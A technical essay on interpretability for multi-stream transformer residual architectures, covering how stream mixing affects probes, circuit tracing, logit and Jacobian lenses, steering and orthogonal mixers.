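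The guarantee for the mean assumes that the columns sum to one, but stopping the normalization early can leave an error in those sums. Li and colleagues started from randomly rescaled matrices and counted the rounds needed to bring the column error down to 0.001. A target mixer with a horizon of 5 needed 13 rounds, one with a horizon of 10 needed 23, and one with a horizon of 50 needed 81. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds. In that test, at least, the mixers that best preserve stream differences also disturb the mean most, because they let some of the differences leak into it.

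A probe on all four streams can in principle do better than one on the mean. Let $C$ be the composite mixer between the write and the probe, and let $P$ be an $n \times d$ matrix of probe weights, whose score $\langle P, X\rangle$ is the sum of the entrywise products. If $C$ is invertible, then

$$\langle P, X\rangle = \big\langle (C^{-1})^{\top} P,\; CX \big\rangle.$$

Every linear probe on the streams before mixing therefore has a counterpart on the mixed streams with exactly the same score. The inverse of the worked mixer, for example, has 1.1875 on the diagonal and −0.0625 elsewhere. No mixer in the model could apply this inverse because it has negative entries, in line with majorization, but a probe can because its weights can be negative.

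The probe needs large weights to undo the mixing. It has to amplify the stream differences 9.3 times to undo ten mixers from the worked example, and about 200 million times to undo 86. After 86 mixers, the differences are far below the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic. Even at moderate depth, training a probe on a limited number of texts may not produce the right weights, because the usual penalty on large weights favors stronger signals.

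Whether amplification hurts accuracy depends on when the noise entered. Noise that was already in the stream differences before mixing shrinks along with the feature, so amplifying both leaves them in their original ratio. Noise from later writes has shrunk less, and the probe amplifies it along with the faded feature.

### Two features that share a direction

Mixing does the most damage when a model uses the same direction for two features and distinguishes them only by stream. Suppose one block writes $v$ to the first stream when the text is French, and another writes $v$ to the second stream when the text contains a date. To tell a French text without a date from an English text with one, a probe needs the contrast between the two streams. Each mixer in the worked example multiplies this contrast by 0.8, so ten mixers reduce it to 0.107 of its original size.

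The next table shows how far apart the two texts are in the amount of $v$ that the probe receives.

| What the probe reads | Gap just after writing | Gap after ten mixers |
|---|---|---|
| first stream | 1 | 0.107 |
| third stream | 0 | 0 |
| stream mean | 0 | 0 |
| first stream minus second | 2 | 0.215 |

The probe on the mean was the safest choice for a single feature, but it is useless here from the start because it detects $v$ but can't distinguish the two reasons for its presence.

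Suppose the two kinds of text are equally common and later writes add normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the difference between the first two streams. The best threshold on that difference classifies 97.7 percent of texts correctly when the contrast is at full strength. After ten mixers, with the same noise, it classifies 58.5 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

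Features with their own directions remain much easier to tell apart. If the French feature uses $v_1$ and the date feature uses a perpendicular direction $v_2$, complete averaging only halves the distance between the two texts in the full state. The remaining difference is in the mean across streams, so further mixing cannot reduce it.

Four streams have $4d$ entries in total, so a model could gain capacity by reusing directions across streams, which would cause collisions. But beyond the horizon only the $d$ entries of the mean survive, as many as in a single-stream model of the same width. A model that needs two features many layers later would have to give them different directions, and training presumably favours that. Reuse makes more sense for features that later blocks need soon after they appear, when their stream is still easy to identify.

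A block is less able than a probe to separate the features because its read weights are positive, so it cannot subtract the second stream from the first. After ten mixers, the first stream contains 0.331 of the French feature and 0.223 of the date feature. A block that reads only this stream receives the same signal from a French text as from a text in which the date feature is about 1.5 times as strong as the French feature. A probe on all four streams can still cancel one feature and isolate the other. High probe accuracy would therefore show that the information survives in the state, but the next block may be unable to use it.

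### Where the bounds stop applying

The contraction bound applies to old differences between streams, but a working model keeps adding new ones. Li and colleagues account for this by adding a term for each write, reduced by all the mixers after it. Suppose every block uses the write weights 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its outputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the mixer from the worked example acts at every sublayer. The differences then settle at a length of about 2.1, while the part of the state due to the mean keeps growing and reaches 9.3 after 86 sublayers. The streams of a deep model can therefore remain different at every depth even though all the older differences have gone, so finding distinct streams late in the network is not evidence that an early feature is still confined to one of them.

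Blocks may also renew an old difference by reading it and writing it back. The bound in *cmHC* accounts for this, using a linear approximation of each block. The factor per sublayer increases from $\lambda'$ to $\lambda' + \ell$, where $\ell$ is the maximum size of the new differences the block can write, relative to the existing ones. If $\lambda' = 0.8$, a block with $\ell = 0.2$ raises the factor to 1, and the bound no longer guarantees any fading.

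The mixers also depend on the token. Li and colleagues' results hold separately for each input, and so does the argument about invertible mixers. A probe that undoes the mixing for one token is usually wrong for the next, but researchers normally fit one set of probe weights to all tokens. For example, the composite mixer might keep the first two streams in place for half of the tokens and swap them for the other half. It is invertible in both cases and shrinks nothing, but the contrast between French and date has opposite signs in the two halves, so a fixed linear probe does no better than chance. Researchers could fix this by recording the mixers and undoing them for each token before training the probe, though a probe on the mean doesn't need this correction.

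Finally, some mixers never spread a feature over all the streams. A mixer that averages the first stream with the second, and the third with the fourth, has a second singular value of 1. No matter how many times it is applied, a feature from the first stream stays in the first two, with an effective stream count of 2. Li and colleagues prove that the second singular value is 1 only when the streams split into groups that exchange nothing, although a mixer may move a whole group to different positions. The mixers in mHC have strictly positive entries, so the groups always exchange something, but the amount can be small. If every entry between the two pairs is 0.001, the horizon is 250 mixers, and the contrast between the pairs retains 71 percent of its strength after 86 mixers.

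When mixers differ, their individual singular values can be a poor guide to the product. Suppose the pairwise mixer is followed by one that averages the first stream with the third and the second with the fourth. Each mixer has a second singular value of 1, so the bound does not guarantee that stream differences shrink at all, yet together the two mixers average all four streams completely.

Conversely, two mixers that each average all the streams when repeated can fail to do so when alternated, as Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga point out for Markov chains in general. For example, a mixer that averages within the pairs and then swaps the second and third streams averages everything when applied twice, and so does its transpose. But if the two alternate, each undoes the other's swap, and a feature from the first stream never occupies more than two streams at once.

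*How to decide consensus?* (2012) proves that an algorithm can determine whether all long products of matrices from a given row-stochastic set approach a matrix with identical rows, but that the problem is NP-hard. An interpretability researcher can avoid this problem by recording the mixers for a particular text, multiplying them, and computing the second singular value of the resulting four-by-four matrix. This value is the largest fraction of any stream difference that the mixing alone could have preserved.

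## Tracing circuits and reading out predictions through mixed streams

The mixers recorded for a text, together with the read and write weights, determine how strongly each sublayer's output reaches each later sublayer. That strength is a single number for each pair of sublayers, so a researcher can follow information through the network without keeping track of the streams.

### One number for each pair of sublayers

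Let $u_l$ again be the output of the block in sublayer $l$. By the time the state $X_m$ arrives at a later sublayer $m$, the write weights of sublayer $l$ and all the mixers in between have acted on $u_l$. The block in sublayer $m$ then receives only the weighted sum $r_m X_m$. Mixing leaves the identical copies of the embedding $x_0$ unchanged, so

$$r_m X_m = (r_m\mathbf{1})\,x_0 + \sum_{l<m} g_{ml}\,u_l, \qquad g_{ml} = r_m\,H_{m-1}\cdots H_{l+1}\,w_l^{\top}.$$

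The path gain from $l$ to $m$, $g_{ml}$, is a single number because it is the product of a row of $n$ numbers, some $n \times n$ matrices, and a column of $n$ numbers, in that order. Neighbouring sublayers have no mixer between them, so their gain is $r_{l+1}w_l^{\top}$. In an ordinary transformer every path gain is one.

The gain multiplies the whole vector $u_l$. If a block wrote "French" along $v$, later blocks receive that contribution along $v$, only stronger or weaker. A model with 86 sublayers has 3,655 pairs of sublayers, and the gains vary from token to token, but computing them requires only products of four-by-four matrices. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the formula holds with the read weights that sublayer $m$ actually applies, which come from the sublayer before it.

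In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the same unfolding to a model with about one billion parameters and four streams. Most sublayers depended mainly on the few before them, but nearly all also drew on some of the earliest ones. The attention block in sublayer 11 contributed so little to the input of sublayer 12 that the two effectively ran in parallel. The embedding contributed to most sublayers but was absent from the final output.

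That last pattern can't arise in the same way in an mHC model. Zhu and colleagues placed no sign constraint on their weights, so contributions could cancel. In mHC, the embedding's coefficient is the sum of the read weights, which are all positive, so a block would have to write the embedding's negative to remove it. The gains between blocks are also positive (between 0 and 8 with four streams), so no pair of sublayers is completely disconnected.

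### What mixing does to the graph

The mixer in the worked example has 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. If one block writes only to the first stream, with weight 1, the path gain to a later block that reads only the first stream falls from 0.85 after one mixer to 0.33 after ten. If the later block reads only the second stream, the gain rises from 0.05 to 0.22.

Suppose there are four such writers and four readers, one of each per stream. Without mixing, the graph has four edges, each with gain 1, because the stream assignment rules out the other twelve possible connections. After ten mixers, the graph has all sixteen edges. The four same-stream edges have gain 0.33 and the other twelve have gain 0.22, so the stream assignment no longer rules out any connection and only weakly distinguishes the original four.

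The general pattern follows from splitting the read and write weights into their averages, $\bar r_m$ and $\bar w_l$, and the deviations from those averages, $r_m'$ and $w_l'$. With $C$ for the composite mixer between the two sublayers,

$$g_{ml} = n\,\bar r_m\,\bar w_l + r_m'\,C\,w_l'^{\top}.$$

The second term depends on whether the two sublayers use the same streams. Its size is at most $\sigma(C)\,\|r_m'\|\,\|w_l'\|$, so it shrinks at the same rate as the stream differences. The remaining term is a product of one number for the reader and one for the writer. Over long distances, a path gain therefore depends on how strongly $l$ writes and how strongly $m$ reads, but not on anything specific to the pair.

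Mixing makes the graph denser than it would be if the streams stayed separate, but no denser than the graph of an ordinary transformer, where every block reads the output of every earlier block at full strength. Researchers already trace circuits in ordinary transformers, using directions to tell which connections matter. In the worst case, complete averaging removes any information about which stream a signal came from, which single-stream models don't provide either.

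### Circuit tracing with frozen weights

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues introduced the most detailed form of circuit tracing, which uses a replacement model to build graphs of features. Barez and colleagues treat this approach as a separate family of circuit discovery methods. It begins with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input using a sparse list of features. Each transcoder feature $i$ reads a direction $e_i$ from the block's input and adds a direction $v_i$ to the output. In the cross-layer version, one feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later blocks.

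The researcher then runs a single prompt and replaces the feed-forward blocks with their transcoders, adding an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from the original block's. They also freeze, at their recorded values, the scaling factors in the normalization steps and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the other features' activations, so it splits exactly into a sum of contributions, which are the edges. The researcher prunes the weak edges, interprets the rest, and checks the result by suppressing features in the real model.

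Very little of this has to change for mHC. The block's input and output have $d$ entries, just as in an ordinary model, so transcoders need no modification (dictionaries trained on the streams themselves are a different matter). The researcher additionally freezes the read weights, write weights and mixers, which for DeepSeek-V4-Flash means 24 numbers per sublayer, or 2,064 per token. The direct edge from feature $i$ in sublayer $l$ to feature $j$ in sublayer $m$ is then

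$$A_{ji} = \frac{a_i\; g_{ml}\; (e_j\cdot v_i)}{s_m},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $s_m$ is the frozen normalization scale. Only the factor $g_{ml}$ is new. Suppose that $a_i = 2$, the overlap $e_j \cdot v_i$ is 0.6 and $s_m = 1$. For a writer on the first stream and a reader on the second, the worked mixer gives an edge of 0.06 after one step and 0.27 after ten.

The nodes remain features, error terms, tokens and outputs. Making every stream at every sublayer a node too would add 344 nodes that compute nothing and only split each edge into many parallel routes. When attention carries a feature from one token to another, the path has two gains. The first uses the weights recorded at the first token, up to the attention block, and the second uses the weights recorded at the second token, from that block on.

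A literature search found no complete circuit trace of an mHC model. The closest work is a LessWrong post, *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, in which the user Realmbird trained an mHC model, an mHC-lite model and an ordinary model for comparison. The two multi-stream models each have 781 million parameters and four streams. Realmbird removed one attention head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the text, first with the rest of the network free to respond and then with all later blocks held at their original outputs. The second measurement isolates the head's direct contribution to the prediction, as a circuit graph does. The post does not mention holding the mixers fixed, so some of that direct effect may come from changes in the mixers after the head was removed.

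Realmbird found familiar components in all three models. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, had their usual attention pattern and appeared in earlier layers of the multi-stream models. Previous-token heads were harder to recognize. In the mHC model, the heads that removal showed to be acting as previous-token heads had the attention pattern of a sink, where many tokens attend to the same position. A search by attention pattern alone would have missed them. The experiment doesn't show whether mixing caused this difficulty. Realmbird lists circuit methods for mHC as future work.

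### What frozen weights hide

Every sublayer computes its read weights, write weights and mixer from the current state, so a feature can affect later computation by changing them. Suppose the second stream contains a date feature, and French text raises a block's read weight for that stream from 0.2 to 0.8. The block now receives four times as much of the date feature. A frozen graph has a strong edge from the date feature to this block, but no edge for the influence of "French".

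Circuit tracing already has this problem with attention. Freezing the attention pattern produces a graph that shows information moving from one token to another but omits the features that made the head attend there. In mHC, the same gap appears at every sublayer, including feed-forward ones.

Freezing the weights also affects contrasts between streams. A block cannot read these contrasts directly because its read weights are positive. But the learned linear map that computes the weights has separate entries for each stream, and these can be negative, so the weights can depend on the contrasts. If two features share a direction and differ only in their stream, the model could still use that difference by adjusting its weights, and the frozen graph would omit this step.

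How much is missing depends on how different the streams are. Write $\delta r$ and $\delta H$ for small changes in the read weights and the mixer. Since the state is $X = \mathbf{1}m + D$,

$$\delta r\,X = (\delta r\,\mathbf{1})\,m + \delta r\,D, \qquad \delta H\,X = \delta H\,D.$$

The second equation has no term in $m$ because the rows of the mixer always sum to one. If the streams are identical, $D$ is zero and changing the mixer has no effect. Changing the read weights then only rescales the block's input, and the normalization at the start of the block undoes that. But a feature that raises all four write weights makes the block's whole contribution larger, and this increase remains in the stream mean.

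| Frozen quantity | Influence missing from the graph | Does averaging the streams remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| attention pattern | a feature makes a head attend to a different token | no |
| read weights | a feature changes which streams a block draws on | yes |
| mixer | a feature changes how the streams recombine | yes |
| write weights | a feature changes how strongly, and to which streams, a block writes | only the choice of streams |

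Strong mixing therefore has an advantage for circuit tracing. It makes the edges less distinct, but it also makes the frozen graph more complete.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden part is modest. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of their model in which all the weights were learned constants, the same for every token. With four streams, validation loss fell from 2.811 for the single-stream baseline to 2.791 with constant weights, and to 2.781 with weights that depended on the input. Constant weights provided about two thirds of the improvement. These hyper-connections were unconstrained, so the share may differ in mHC. Average loss is also a poor guide to a particular prompt, where one large change in a write weight could matter a lot. To check a given graph, a researcher can suppress a feature in the real model twice, once with the weights frozen and once with the model recomputing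 them, and compare the outputs.

### Reading a prediction from four streams

Researchers use the logit lens to see what a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. They take the residual stream at that layer and apply the final normalization and the unembedding, the matrix that turns a residual vector into a score for each vocabulary token. In a multi-stream model, they must first combine the streams into a single vector, which they can do in several ways.

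In the original hyper-connections, the model adds the streams at the end, so the sum is the natural choice for reading out predictions. DeepSeek-V4 combines them using a learned head with weights that depend on the state, so a plain average is not equivalent. *HyperDFlash* (2026), which speeds up DeepSeek-V4 by training a small network to draft several tokens at once, averaged the streams when computing one of its training targets. It lists the resulting bias among its limitations, and kept it small by giving that target little weight. The size of the bias again depends on $D$, because the head's output is a multiple of the stream mean plus a weighted sum of the stream differences. When the streams are nearly identical, the average and the head give nearly the same prediction.

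Realmbird applied the logit lens to individual streams. On the example prompt, several streams of the mHC model produced the same top token, "floor", at the last layer, while the streams of the mHC-lite model produced "sofa", "floor" and "end". The mHC model's predictions also became readable earlier, reaching 90 percent of their final accuracy by layer 22, compared with layer 31 in the ordinary model and layer 35 in mHC-lite. All three models had a final accuracy of about 38.2 percent.

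Predictions became readable nine layers earlier in the mHC model than in the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect if averaging made them harder to read. But in mHC-lite, whose mixers are also doubly stochastic, they became readable four layers later than in the ordinary model. With only one model of each kind, these differences could come from chance variation between training runs. Realmbird does not know why the two designs differ.

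### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, because it assumes that a concept already has the direction it will have at the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The idea is to change the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ and see how the final residual stream changes at that token and all later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. That matrix depends on the text, so they average it:

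$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

over tokens $t$, later tokens $t' \ge t$ and a thousand prompts. The result is one $d \times d$ matrix per layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding, and look at the highest-ranked tokens. These are words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, which need not be the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the text. The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted the lens with attention patterns frozen, and their qualitative results held up.

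Fitting takes the most compute. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each prompt takes one forward pass and $d$ backward passes, one for each entry of the final vector. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash that is 4,096 backward passes per prompt, though many of them can run together.

With four streams, the full lens would have one matrix per stream, $J^{(1)}$ to $J^{(4)}$. A backward pass yields the derivatives for all streams at once, so fitting four matrices would take no more passes than fitting one, only four times the storage. With each stream written as a column, $m + D_i$, the readout before normalization would be

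$$\sum_i J^{(i)}(m + D_i) = \Big(\sum_i J^{(i)}\Big)m + \sum_i J^{(i)} D_i.$$

If the four matrices are equal, the last term is zero because the stream differences add up to zero, and one matrix applied to the stream mean is enough. The matrices should be similar when the mixers even out a change to one stream before many blocks have read it. If mixing is weak, or if the blocks just after layer $\ell$ read much more from some streams than from others, a single matrix loses information.

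Averaging the Jacobian over tokens also causes problems, because the path gains it contains vary from token to token. If a gain is 0.8 for half of the tokens and 0.1 for the rest, the lens uses 0.45, which is wrong for all of them. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, might help. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it as sorting activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian within each, and combining the eight averages with weights fitted on tasks where the intermediate step is known. They used it on a single-stream model to search for hidden behaviours planted by fine-tuning, and it improved their weight-based method in all twelve settings. The plain J-lens was less consistent, partly because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers.

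### The lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash

Researchers have published two such lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a standard J-lens and a modified one. According to the accompanying Hugging Face card, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, both come from 25 prompts of at most 128 tokens, taken from the Pile, a large public text collection, and use the second-to-last layer as the target. Gurnee and colleagues used forty times as many prompts.

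The modified version, which its developers call the R-lens, treats some factors as constants in the backward pass, including the normalization scales, the router that assigns tokens to expert networks, and the mHC coefficients. Freezing the mHC coefficients produces the path gains, so the R-lens averages derivatives along frozen paths. It also splits credit evenly between any two signals that a feed-forward block multiplies, and scales the gradient through one always-active expert by four.

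A second card, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers eight models and gives the width of the DeepSeek lens as 4,096, so each layer has one matrix of ordinary size rather than one per stream. Neither card explains how the four streams become a vector of 4,096 entries. The fit might use the average, the sum or a single stream, and this choice determines what the lens can miss. For instance, a lens fitted to the average cannot detect a signal carried only by differences between streams.

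The evaluation in the Alignment Forum post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* uses prompts that require a concept the text does not state. In "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the unstated concept is "Mars". Other prompts contain a misspelled word, call for an opposite in Spanish, hint at a concept such as fame, or set up a rhyme. A lens passes at a given layer if the concept is among its ten highest-ranked tokens.

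The R-lens did better than the J-lens on all models except the smallest dense one and the smallest mixture-of-experts one, and its advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one example, from a model the post doesn't name, "Japan" appeared in the R-lens readout on the word "sushi" at layer 2, but in the J-lens readout only at layer 14. To test whether the directions matter causally, the researchers removed the lens direction for the intermediate concept from the activations on 30 two-step questions and sampled each answer eight times. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions, and the difference was especially clear on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

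This is good evidence that a trained mHC model has concepts with usable directions of ordinary width, some of them readable in early layers. It is much weaker evidence about mixing. The R-lens also helped on models with a single residual stream, so freezing the mHC coefficients can't explain the whole advantage. Its developers also chose the DeepSeek variant because it scored best among several. Comparing two lenses that differ only in whether the mHC coefficients are frozen would show how much information is carried by changes in them.

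The example also shows that the depth at which a concept appears depends heavily on the tool, since the two lenses placed the same word twelve layers apart in the same model. The researchers trained linear probes to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and used the first layer where the probes reached near-perfect accuracy as a rough estimate of how early a lens could succeed. The R-lens came closer to that layer than the J-lens, and for landmarks it succeeded even earlier than the probes.

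Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that all Jacobian lenses have a limitation, because a derivative measures the response to every possible small change, including changes that lead to activations the model never has in practice. They trained a small add-on that erased concepts from a J-lens readout without changing the model's outputs. This limitation might especially affect a lens fitted separately to each stream. In a strongly mixed model, older features are almost equal across streams, so changing such a feature in one stream alone creates a state that normal text would rarely produce.

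### Steering at the block output

There is also an informal experiment in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. DwarfStar 4 (DS4) is a program for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on local hardware, and its documentation, DS4's *Directional Steering*, describes a method that avoids the choice of stream. It runs 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information either tersely or at length, and averages the difference in the feed-forward outputs. This gives one direction $v$ with 4,096 entries for each of the 43 layers. During generation the program replaces each feed-forward output $u$ with

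$$u - c\,(v\cdot u)\,v.$$

Setting $c = 1$ removes the terse direction, and setting $c = -1$ doubles it. The edit happens before the write weights distribute the block's output over the streams, so the path gains carry it to later blocks with the rest of that output.

When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering, 67 with $c = -1$ and 140 with $c = 1$. Its answer to a question about what DNS does grew from 44 words to 171 with $c = 2$. These are only a few outputs, and answer length is easy to change by prompting. Sean Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (2026), calls the steering feature "very rudimentary". Still, steering worked with a single direction per layer, computed as for an ordinary transformer. The documentation does not compare this with adding the same direction to one stream, where the result would depend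 on which later blocks read that stream before the mixers spread the edit to the others.

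## When the mixing preserves length exactly

Averaging loses information because it shrinks the differences between streams. Several research designs use mixers that spread features across the streams without shrinking anything, so they show which difficulties come from spreading alone.

### Why exact preservation needs negative weights

An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, and the squares of the entries in each of its rows add up to one. In a doubly stochastic matrix, the entries lie between 0 and 1, and each row and column adds up to one. Squaring such an entry makes it smaller unless it is 0 or 1, so a row can meet both conditions only if it has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A matrix that is both orthogonal and doubly stochastic is therefore a permutation matrix.

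Li and colleagues prove an approximate version. If a doubly stochastic mixer for four streams never shrinks a difference by more than 1 percent, it is close to a permutation matrix, with entries of at most 0.16 wherever the nearest permutation has zeros.

Trained mixers can stay near a permutation other than the identity. *cmHC* reports that when mHC-lite models started with mixers close to such a permutation, the average mixer was still close to it after 10,000 training steps. A feature in such a model stays concentrated but keeps changing streams, so it can be tracked by following the permutation but not by watching only the first stream.

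A mixer needs some negative entries to mix streams without losing anything. It can then subtract one stream from another, so a new stream is no longer an average of the old ones.

### Turning the differences while keeping the mean

An orthogonal mixer whose rows sum to one leaves the stream mean unchanged. Li and colleagues show that every such mixer has the form

$$H = \frac{J}{n} + U Z U^{\top},$$

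where $J$ is the matrix of ones and the $n-1$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular patterns of length one that each sum to zero. The first term carries the mean. The second turns the stream differences by means of $Z$, an orthogonal matrix with one row and column fewer than $H$. With four streams, $Z$ is a rotation or reflection of ordinary three-dimensional space.

In the tetrahedron from the majorization argument, averaging pulls a feature from its corner toward the centre. A length-preserving mixer moves it over the sphere through the four corners, so it never gets closer to the centre. The two-channel theorem still holds, but the differences now last indefinitely.

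*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* proposes a compromise in which the mixers also keep the mean and allow negative entries, but learned factors, at most one in size, scale different patterns of differences between streams. The model can therefore preserve some patterns and shrink others. The paper suggests that doubly stochastic mixers stay near the identity because any real mixing would lose some of the differences.

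### Spreading a feature and getting it back

One mixer of the mean-preserving kind is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}J - I,$$

which has −1/2 on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else. It sends a feature with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) to (−1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the point on the sphere directly opposite the starting corner. Since $J^2 = 4J$,

$$M^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}J^2 - J + I = I,$$

so a second application sends the feature back to the first stream.

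With negative weights, the best measure of a stream's share is its squared weight. After one application, each stream has a quarter of the total, so the effective stream count goes from 1 to 4 and then back to 1. Majorization rules out a return to 1 for doubly stochastic mixers, but it doesn't apply to $M$, which has negative entries.

Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan build their doubly stochastic mixers by squaring every entry of an orthogonal matrix, which always produces a doubly stochastic one. Squaring the entries of $M$ gives 1/4 everywhere, which is complete averaging. One application of $M$ therefore spreads a feature from a single stream as evenly as complete averaging does, but because $M$ has both positive and negative entries, it preserves information that averaging would destroy.

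The two features that share a direction, French in the first stream and a date in the second, also remain distinguishable. Their contrast changes from (1, −1, 0, 0) to (−1, 1, 0, 0), which reverses its sign but preserves its strength. A probe on the difference between the two streams would work as well after 86 mixers as after none, if the researcher knows whether the number of mixers is odd or even. Unlike averaging, orthogonal mixing can be undone without large probe weights, because the inverse of an orthogonal mixer is its transpose, which amplifies neither the feature nor the noise.

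### Rotations in four dimensions

*oHC* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces orthogonal hyper-connections, whose mixers are rotations (orthogonal matrices without reflection). They don't have to preserve the mean.

For four streams, Guo and colleagues build each rotation from two unit quaternions. A quaternion is a list of four numbers with its own multiplication rule, usually written $a_1 + a_2 i + a_3 j + a_4 k$, and a unit quaternion has length one. If $x$ is a feature's list of four stream weights, read as a quaternion, the mixer computes

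$$x \mapsto p\,x\,\bar q,$$

where $\bar q$ is $q$ with the signs of its last three numbers reversed. Every rotation in four dimensions has this form, as nLab's *SO(4)* explains. Each mixer entry is a sum of products, with fixed signs, of one number from $p$ and one from $q$, so the model doesn't need repeated normalization. According to Guo and colleagues, the method adds no parameters and constructs a mixer faster than mHC does.

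One example is the rotation with $p = (1+i+j+k)/2$ and $q = 1$. The table shows how a feature that starts in the first stream changes under this rotation, under $M$, and under the averaging mixer that keeps 80 percent of each stream.

| Mixers applied | Averaging mixer | $M$ | Quaternion rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | (−½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
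| 2 | (0.73, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−½, ½, ½, ½) |
| 3 | (0.63, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12) | (−½, ½, ½, ½) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Length after 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Under the rotation, the feature's average over the streams goes from 0.25 to 0.5, back to 0.25 and then to −0.25, although no block has written anything. A feature that starts in the second stream has weights (−½, ½, ½, −½) after one rotation, so its average is zero. A probe on the stream mean, the safest choice for a single feature in mHC, would detect this feature at first, fail to detect it one sublayer later, and then detect it again with the opposite sign.

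A different fixed combination of streams may not help. *The geometry of proper quaternion random variables* (2015) explains that a rotation in three dimensions always leaves an axis in place, but one in four dimensions can move every point except the origin. The rotation in the table does this, turning every list of weights by 60 degrees.

$M$ involves a reflection, so Guo and colleagues' design excludes it. But following $M$ with a swap of the last two streams gives a rotation that has the same effect on this feature and also undoes itself when repeated. *The EΔ-MHC-Geo Transformer* (2026) allows reflections through a learned gate that moves between a rotation and a reflection, and tests the design in models with about 1.8 million parameters. A training penalty pushes the gate toward one end or the other. Between the two ends, the determinant passes from +1 to −1 through zero, and at zero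 the mixer erases some combination of the streams.

### Results from trained models

Guo and colleagues found that orthogonal hyper-connections outperformed an ordinary single-stream model, a version whose mixer was fixed at the identity, and mHC on a range of downstream tasks. The identity also preserves every length, so the advantage over the fixed mixer must come from the exchange between streams.

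Guo and colleagues attribute the benefit to content moving between the mean and the differences. According to Li and colleagues, Guo's group supports this with an intervention experiment and argues that mixers restricted to preserving the mean would miss the main advantage of rotations. The drawback is that an early block's contribution to the mean no longer stays there.

They also multiplied 24 trained mHC mixers, the number in twelve transformer layers, and found that the product had numerical rank one. The only doubly stochastic matrix of rank one replaces every stream with the average of all the streams. Numerical rank ignores singular values below a cutoff, so the result depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of one thousandth, for instance, each mixer would have to shrink the differences between streams to about 0.75 of their size on average. That is much stronger mixing than *How Does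 mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* reports for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Differences in training could explain the disagreement. In *JPmHC*, Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026) calculate how far training can move a doubly stochastic mixer before the product of all the mixers loses the differences between streams. This limit depends on how close to the identity the mixer starts and on weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training. In a small language model that started very close to the identity, the stream differences survived training almost intact. With strong weight decay on their parameters, the mixers reached that limit 86 percent of the way through training, close to the predicted 81 to 83 percent.

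Sengupta and colleagues also trained models with orthogonal mixers:

| Test | Doubly stochastic | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, three accuracy measures | 36.5%, 46.8%, 56.1% | 40.5%, 53.1%, 62.7% |
| Language modelling, loss | 3.23 | 3.24 |

ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. The model trained on it has seven million parameters and reuses its layers, so a signal passes through 84 mixers per training step. In the doubly stochastic version, each mixer initially shrank the differences between streams to about 0.3 of their size, which left practically one stream. The orthogonal version did better, but the evidence is weak because Sengupta and colleagues trained each version only once and reported its best checkpoints, and the two versions also had different kinds of read and write weights. By the last checkpoints, the gap in accuracy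 on a single attempt had nearly closed.

The language-model comparison used three runs of each version, with the same kind of read and write weights in both. The orthogonal version had no advantage, as the paper's theory predicted for a model whose doubly stochastic mixers barely shrink anything. So lossless mixing doesn't automatically make a better language model, and the scores don't measure how easily a researcher could find features in either version.

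### Whether a single stream still means anything

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the model treats differently from other directions. The entries of an ordinary residual stream have no such status before training, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites evidence that training gives some of them unusual statistics. We can ask the same about the $n$ streams by trying to rotate them. Let $R$ be any orthogonal $n \times n$ matrix, and replace

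$$X \to RX, \qquad H \to RHR^{\top}, \qquad r \to rR^{\top}, \qquad w^{\top} \to Rw^{\top}.$$

Every block receives the same input as before, so the model computes the same function. If the architecture allows all the new coefficients, nothing in the architecture distinguishes the original streams from the rotated ones.

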